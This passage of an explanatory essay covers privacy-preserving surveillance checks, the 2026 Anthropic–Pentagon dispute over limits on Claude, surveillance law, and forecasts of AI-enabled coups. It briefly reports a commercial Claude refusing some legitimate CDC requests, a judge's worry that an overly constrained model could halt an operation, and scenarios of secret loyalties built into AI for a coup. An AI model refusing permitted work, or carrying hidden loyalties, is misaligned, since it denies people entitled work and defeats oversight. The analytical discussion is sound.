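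These defences would be of little use to a dictator, because records of DNA orders don't reveal people's political views and air filters don't record conversations. Bostrom supports such measures as a sensible start, but he cautions that each covers only some dangers and might work only for a time. None would have helped, for example, if nuclear bombs could be made from glass, metal and batteries.

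### Checks that reveal only what they need to

A sniffer dog at an airport can find explosives without showing anyone what else is in a suitcase. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that automated checks could likewise give people more privacy than human ones, so that improving security need not always reduce privacy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea. *Structured transparency* means designing a flow of information so that each person learns what they need for an agreed purpose and nothing else. The designers have to protect the data that goes in, limit what the result reveals, let people verify the data and the result, and settle who may change the rules.

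Some tools for limiting what surveillance reveals already exist. Suppose a security agency has a list of 500 suspected bomb-makers and a chain of garden shops has a list of two million customers. A technique called *private set intersection* lets computers compare the two lists in encrypted form. The agency sees only the names that appear on both, and the shops don't learn whom it suspects.

Another tool splits the key to an archive so that no one can search it alone. Suppose the key is 58. A computer picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 83, and gives it to a judge. It gives a privacy regulator 75, because 83 plus 75 is 158, and the last two digits are the key. Neither the judge nor the regulator can learn anything about the key from one number, since every key from 0 to 99 is still possible, but they can recover it together. Real keys are far longer. Bostrom mentions a design of this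 kind, in which several independent bodies must agree before a surveillance system will operate.

Splitting the key between a judge and a regulator would stop a curious clerk, and probably a corrupt police chief. But a president who appoints both can get both halves. He can also leave the software's privacy protections intact and replace its list of bomb-makers with a list of opposition donors. The software would then find the donors while protecting everyone else's privacy. Such designs therefore work best where courts and regulators are already independent, and there they could give those bodies a real veto.

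### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American company Anthropic tried to stop the US government from using its AI model, Claude, for domestic mass surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 under contracts that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits therefore did little to protect people outside the United States.

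The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

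Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

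Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation later that month. In Washington, three appeal judges refused on 8 April to suspend the other while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war.

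### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's main argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post reported by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company". If suppliers could choose among lawful missions, one might refuse to help with surveillance and another to help defend an ally, and the public would have no say in either decision. Congress and the courts already decide what the armed forces may do. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

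There was also a practical argument. A commander who relies on a model has good reason to want to know beforehand what it will refuse to do. According to Michael, Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits, but officials would have had to call the company in real time to get one. An Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Anthropic helped fix the problem.

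Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never tried to stop a particular operation. It was setting conditions for the sale of a product, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, which was a judgement about its own product. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This is a serious objection to the standard of lawful use, because if agencies may legally buy location records and combine them with public posts, a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out very detailed surveillance of ordinary citizens.

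The democratic argument is stronger for operations abroad than for surveillance at home, because elections give a government its authority, and a government that watches its voters closely may weaken those elections. Still, a company is a poor substitute for a legislature, because Anthropic could change its policy next year, or change owners, and no citizen could appeal.

### Two courts, two answers

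Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, gave its own on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains an important difference between the laws: the one in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one.

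| Issue | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No; the department had no real basis for expecting sabotage | Yes; the company can build restrictions into Claude, whatever its motives |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did it matter that the department skipped required procedures? | Yes | No; they would not have changed the outcome |
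| What is the effect? | The designation and the government-wide ban are blocked | The department can remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department |

Lin found the evidence thin. The government relied on a four-page memo, and by then it had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. She also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. She wrote that the department could choose any supplier but could not punish a critic.

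Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought the danger lay in how Anthropic trains its models. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

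The Washington judges said they did not disagree with Lin's conclusions, because she was applying a different law. The difference in law explains the courts' disagreement about supply chain risk better than their disagreement about free speech, because on free speech both were asking why the same officials had acted. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), calls the findings on this point inconsistent. It also asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk.

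On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that the request's supporters included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in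 three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and such petitions usually fail.

### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract. Lin found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. Officials could therefore have broken them in secret. They instead demanded that Anthropic remove the limits, which suggests that they expected to obey them, or at least that they didn't want to risk being caught.

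A refusal built into the model itself would be harder for officials to ignore. But the Washington majority treated the company's ability to build in such refusals as the risk. Davidson and colleagues hope that military AI will refuse to take part in a coup. Under this ruling, a supplier that trained a model to refuse might also lose its contracts if the department considered the refusals a threat to work it had authorised. Such safeguards would therefore depend on the government's willingness to accept them.

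The department could also use other suppliers. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, and he told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said the contract permitted all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance. After criticism, it announced added wording against "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard too. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though OpenAI is a direct competitor of Anthropic.

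The word "intentionally" could make OpenAI's terms much weaker than Anthropic's, though the two may look similar. An agency that searches foreigners' messages and finds thousands of Americans' replies can say it collected those replies unintentionally. The strength of the promise depends on who checks, and outsiders can't inspect classified work.

One company's refusal is a weak restraint when there are many suppliers. If each of five companies had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five would refuse would be 33 per cent. With ten companies it would be 11 per cent. A government can also run freely available models on its own computers without any company's agreement. Anthropic's refusal did force the demand into public view, where judges, rival companies and voters could respond to it. It also showed other companies that refusing can be expensive.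 Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

### What European law forbids

Laws apply to every supplier, and the European Union's AI Act has banned several surveillance practices since February 2025. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security camera footage, and police may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile. The Act also bans certain kinds of social scoring, including some practices in Tirole's model.

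Under the EU's AI Act, police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. These exceptions are fairly narrow, but a much wider one exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act altogether. A government that wants to watch a protest movement therefore has a strong reason to call it a security threat, and the people it watches may never know they have anything to challenge.

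In 2025, Hungary's parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify and fine people who took part. Critics argued that this violated the EU's AI Act, but the Act's ban on live recognition doesn't cover software that compares photographs after the event, for which the rules are looser. The march went ahead anyway in June, with more than 100,000 people by the organisers' estimate.

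### What American law leaves open

American limits on surveillance depend heavily on how an agency gets its data. An agency that buys location records from a broker, for example, may not need a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana restricted such purchases by its own state agencies in 2025, but its law can't bind the FBI or the Pentagon.

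Foreign intelligence rules leave another gap. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. The agencies also collect what Americans write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collected messages for a particular American. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for most such searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

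The FBI's searches for information about Americans fell from nearly three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, after it changed its systems and required more staff to justify their searches. This is good evidence that internal rules can restrain an agency whose leaders want to comply or fear losing the programme, but a director who wanted more searches could relax many of those rules.

Police can't get location data from a company that doesn't hold it. In a *geofence* search, police ask a company for every phone that was near a given place at a given time, which could identify everyone at a demonstration. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that warrants for such searches were unconstitutional, while judges elsewhere let prosecutors use the results. Google, which had received most of the requests, announced in December 2023 that it would begin storing users' location history on their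 own phones. After the change, it no longer held a central archive of that history to search, whatever the courts decided. Police could still seek location data from phone networks, data brokers and other apps.

Deleting data constrains a future government more than a promise not to look at it, because a new president can't search an archive that doesn't exist. Ordering companies to start collecting again takes time and involves many people who might object or leak. But governments can still weaken protections of this kind. In February 2025, after the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, the company stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain. Because Apple did so openly, those users at least knew they didn't have the protection.

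## Forecasts, expert surveys and country ratings

Anyone weighing Bostrom's case for more surveillance needs some idea of how likely a lasting dictatorship is. Caplan offered a probability in 2008, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, has given an estimate in interviews, and 80,000 Hours has published a rough calculation. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and forecasters with strong track records (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The estimates range from 0.3 to about 25 per cent, largely because they concern different events.

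| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years | Next 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Someone uses new technology to gain a decisive advantage over rivals and entrench their rule | Roughly the next century | 0.3% |
| Davidson | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | About 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Two of eight large democracies become authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | By 2040 | About 25% |
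| Saeri and colleagues | Centralised power causes catastrophic harm, even with some precautions | Five years | Over 10% |

### World government and the 5 per cent

Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent is more than 16 times the 80,000 Hours estimate of 0.3 per cent, but it covers a thousand years rather than a century. If the danger were the same in every century, Caplan's estimate would be about 0.5 per cent per century, which is close to 0.3. The agreement is partly luck, because Caplan's regime has to rule the whole world and survive for a millennium, and he was thinking more about genetic screening and political unification than about AI.

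He also gave estimates for different circumstances, in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes. If genetic tests for personality became cheap and accurate, his estimate would fall to 3 per cent where parents were free to use them as they liked, and rise to 10 per cent where governments regulated them heavily. The number of countries affects his estimate far more. He puts the risk at 0.1 per cent if that number doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and 25 per cent if it falls to one.

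These figures imply roughly how likely he thought a single world state was. If the only possibilities were one country or at least as many as today, he would need to give the single state about a 20 per cent chance for the weighted average to be 5 per cent. Allowing for worlds with, say, thirty countries would change that figure. Someone who thinks the world's governments will never unite could accept all of Caplan's reasoning and still put the risk near 0.1 per cent.

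### Rebuilding the 0.3 per cent

80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that future technologies, particularly AI, make permanent entrenchment technically possible, a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group then tries to use them for this, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds.

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003, or about 0.3 per cent

Changing the guesses moves the answer a long way:

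| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| The technology is certain to arrive | 1.25% |
| Someone is certain to try | 1.25% |
| Any attempt is certain to succeed | 6.25% |
| 75% chance that someone tries, 20% chance of success | 3.75% |
| All three guesses halved | 0.04% |

The table is more useful for comparing the assumptions than for predicting the future. Raising either of the first two guesses to certainty would multiply the overall estimate by four, while raising the third would multiply it by twenty. The largest disagreements are therefore likely to be about whether rivals and citizens could stop an attempt, and research on that question could change the estimate most. The estimate is very unreliable as a forecast, because if each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 8 per cent. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about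 all three guesses.

The second guess seems low for a whole century. The same page describes Chinese emperors who took immortality elixirs and Kim Il Sung's transfusions of young people's blood, so some rulers have clearly wanted to stay for ever. If ten rulers had access to the technology, and each independently had a 25 per cent chance of trying and a 5 per cent chance of succeeding if he tried, the total risk would be about 3 per cent, nearly ten times the original figure. Their chances of success might not be independent, though, since whatever stopped one ruler might stop them all.

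The third guess also doesn't cover every danger the page lists. For example, a totalitarian government in a single large country might buy, copy or steal the technology and use it to oppress its own people indefinitely. The calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, but such a government might only need its rivals to leave it alone. If the country were large enough, this would still be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

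80,000 Hours expects success to be unlikely partly because other people would fight hard to prevent it, so its low estimate is a poor reason not to resist. In Hadshar's later profile, the organisation also treats AI-enabled concentration of power, a much broader problem, as one of the most pressing in the world.

### A coup in the United States

Davidson gave his estimate in July 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). In the transcript, which The Cognitive Revolution published as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he guessed a risk of "10% or something" for the United States over 30 years. He would have said about 2 per cent based on existing political trends alone, ignoring AI. Asked about the next five years, he said there was a risk but gave no number.

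The next month, in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, he again said 10 per cent, this time without specifying a time period, and called the figure "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will want more power. He is less sure that any of them would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into the AI, or that it would work. He suggested giving two such steps a 40 per cent chance each, which makes a 16 per cent chance of both. For the total to be 10 per cent, everything else the coup needs would have to have a combined chance of about 63 per cent.

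While explaining this, Davidson wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or a president could stage the coup. If each route independently had a 10 per cent chance, the total would be 19 per cent. He works on this danger professionally, so he knows the scenarios well, but researchers who think a danger is negligible seldom spend years on it.

Davidson expects the danger to rise and then pass, once AI systems throughout the government and the army have rules that stop anyone using them to seize power. It would therefore be a mistake to extend his figure to a century by assuming a constant risk, which would give about 30 per cent. His estimate also depends on very rapid progress in AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will transform institutions so soon.

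A coup isn't necessarily permanent. The United States has only about 4 per cent of the world's population, so losing its democracy would not by itself affect enough people to meet the threshold for a catastrophe. Davidson told AXRP that an American dictator might also force other countries to pay extortionate prices for AI they couldn't get elsewhere. He thinks someone is more likely to use AI to seize or cement power in China and Russia, where the leader already controls much of the state.

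### What the two panels were asked

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit would classify as authoritarian in its democracy index in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, already are. The median expert expects about two in 2040. In a scenario where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert sees about a 25 per cent chance that at least four will be classified as authoritarian, and a 5 per cent chance that at least five will.

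These answers are not evidence that AI turns a stable forecast into an alarming one, because someone whose best guess is two can still think there is a one in four chance of four. It would be fairer to compare the 25 per cent with the chance of the same outcome if progress were slow. The rapid scenario may also never happen. If, for illustration, it had a 20 per cent chance, it would contribute only 5 percentage points to the overall risk.

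The panel's question about global catastrophe covers only events that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, so a lasting dictatorship would count only if it killed that many people that quickly. The median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe of this kind a 10 per cent chance by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2 per cent if it is slow.

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The panel rated 24 risks over three rounds, and centralised power and false information were among the five most severe. The experts thought pragmatic precautions would bring the chance of catastrophic harm from false information down to 10 per cent or less within five years, but leave it above 10 per cent for centralised power.

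This five-year figure is more than 30 times the one 80,000 Hours gives for a century because it counts as a catastrophe anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or vast intangible harm such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. An expert could give a high probability by imagining a costly abuse of economic power, without expecting anyone to become impossible to remove. Saeri and colleagues recognise that experts may have had different harms in mind, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

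### What AI researchers worry about

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, about 15 per cent of those invited. It asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. One of them, as quoted in TIME's *Katja Grace*, was "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population".

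Seventy-three per cent of the researchers thought that authoritarian control deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 per cent said the same about the manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion. Deepfakes ranked highest, at 86 per cent, DailyAI reports. But each scenario in the survey drew substantial or extreme concern from at least a third of the researchers, according to AI Impacts.

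Concern is also different from probability, since a researcher might be extremely concerned about something she gives a 2 per cent chance, or about something already happening in Xinjiang. The question didn't cover whether rulers would succeed in staying in power, and AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on how dictatorships fall.

Because so many people did not reply, the sample could have been unusually worried or relaxed about AI. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This eases concern about differences between groups, but within each group the people who cared most about AI's dangers might still have been the most likely to answer.

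The project published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 2,052 of 19,874 people replied (10 per cent), and 1,580 remained after those invited by mistake were removed. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

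Its most quoted result is that the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about the risk of dictatorship, because the question combines several outcomes. A respondent who expected one person to rule everyone else for ever might have counted that as a loss of human power, or might not have, because a human would still be in charge.

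Wording can change the answers by decades. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with samples that may overrepresent people optimistic about what AI can do.

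### Turning judgements into country ratings

Ratings of countries also rely on experts, but they describe the recent past. The American organisation Freedom House publishes *Freedom on the Net*, which scores internet freedom from 0 to 100. For each country, an analyst proposes scores on 21 questions about access to the internet, limits on content and violations of users' rights. Freedom House staff and other reviewers then compare the proposals across countries and settle the final scores. State surveillance of internet activity accounts for at most 6 of the 100 points, so a government could greatly strengthen its surveillance and lose very few points.

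The 2025 edition found that global internet freedom had fallen for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 28 of the 72 countries it covered and improved in 17.

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, covers nearly every country and draws on more than 4,000 experts. It usually aims for at least five experts on each question that requires judgement. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem also asks them to rate imaginary countries. If one expert gives an imaginary country a 3 where most give it a 2, a statistical model treats her 3 for a real country as closer to a 2. The model gives more weight to experts whose ratings seem reliable, and V-Dem publishes an uncertainty range with each result.

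V-Dem's 2025 report counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic and 19 that were becoming more democratic. It classified 91 countries as autocracies and 88 as democracies at the end of 2024. An earlier V-Dem count, which 80,000 Hours cites, had 91 democracies, only three more. These totals don't show large declines in democracy within countries that stayed in the same category.

Neither trend shows that AI is responsible. Internet freedom was already falling before 2012, when police had little of the AI they use now. Governments can also lower their scores without AI. Sania and colleagues point to internet shutdowns and bans on news sites and social media. They argue that AI doesn't originate authoritarian practices, though it can extend their reach and make them cheaper. Repression may also lead to AI surveillance rather than result from it, since governments becoming more repressive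 have more reason to buy surveillance systems.

The ratings themselves make the problem harder. If experts lower a country's score because they have read about its new cameras, researchers will find a correlation between cameras and low scores even if the cameras have changed nothing else. Experts might also have become more pessimistic about democracy everywhere. In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng reported that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little evidence of a global decline in democracy. Those measures could miss real damage, because a government can intimidate judges and journalists for years before the effects appear in election results.

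### What the public will accept

The public is less worried than experts about some of AI's dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public gave this a 35 per cent chance, and the median expert gave it 62 per cent.

People may also support surveillance they expect the police to abuse. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in November 2021, 46 per cent thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society and 27 per cent thought it would be bad. Yet about two thirds expected the police to use it to track everyone's location at all times. The 46 per cent and the two thirds must overlap, so at least one American in ten expected constant tracking and still thought the technology would be good for society. They were judging police forces that answer to elected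 politicians, and might feel differently about the same technology under a government they couldn't vote out.
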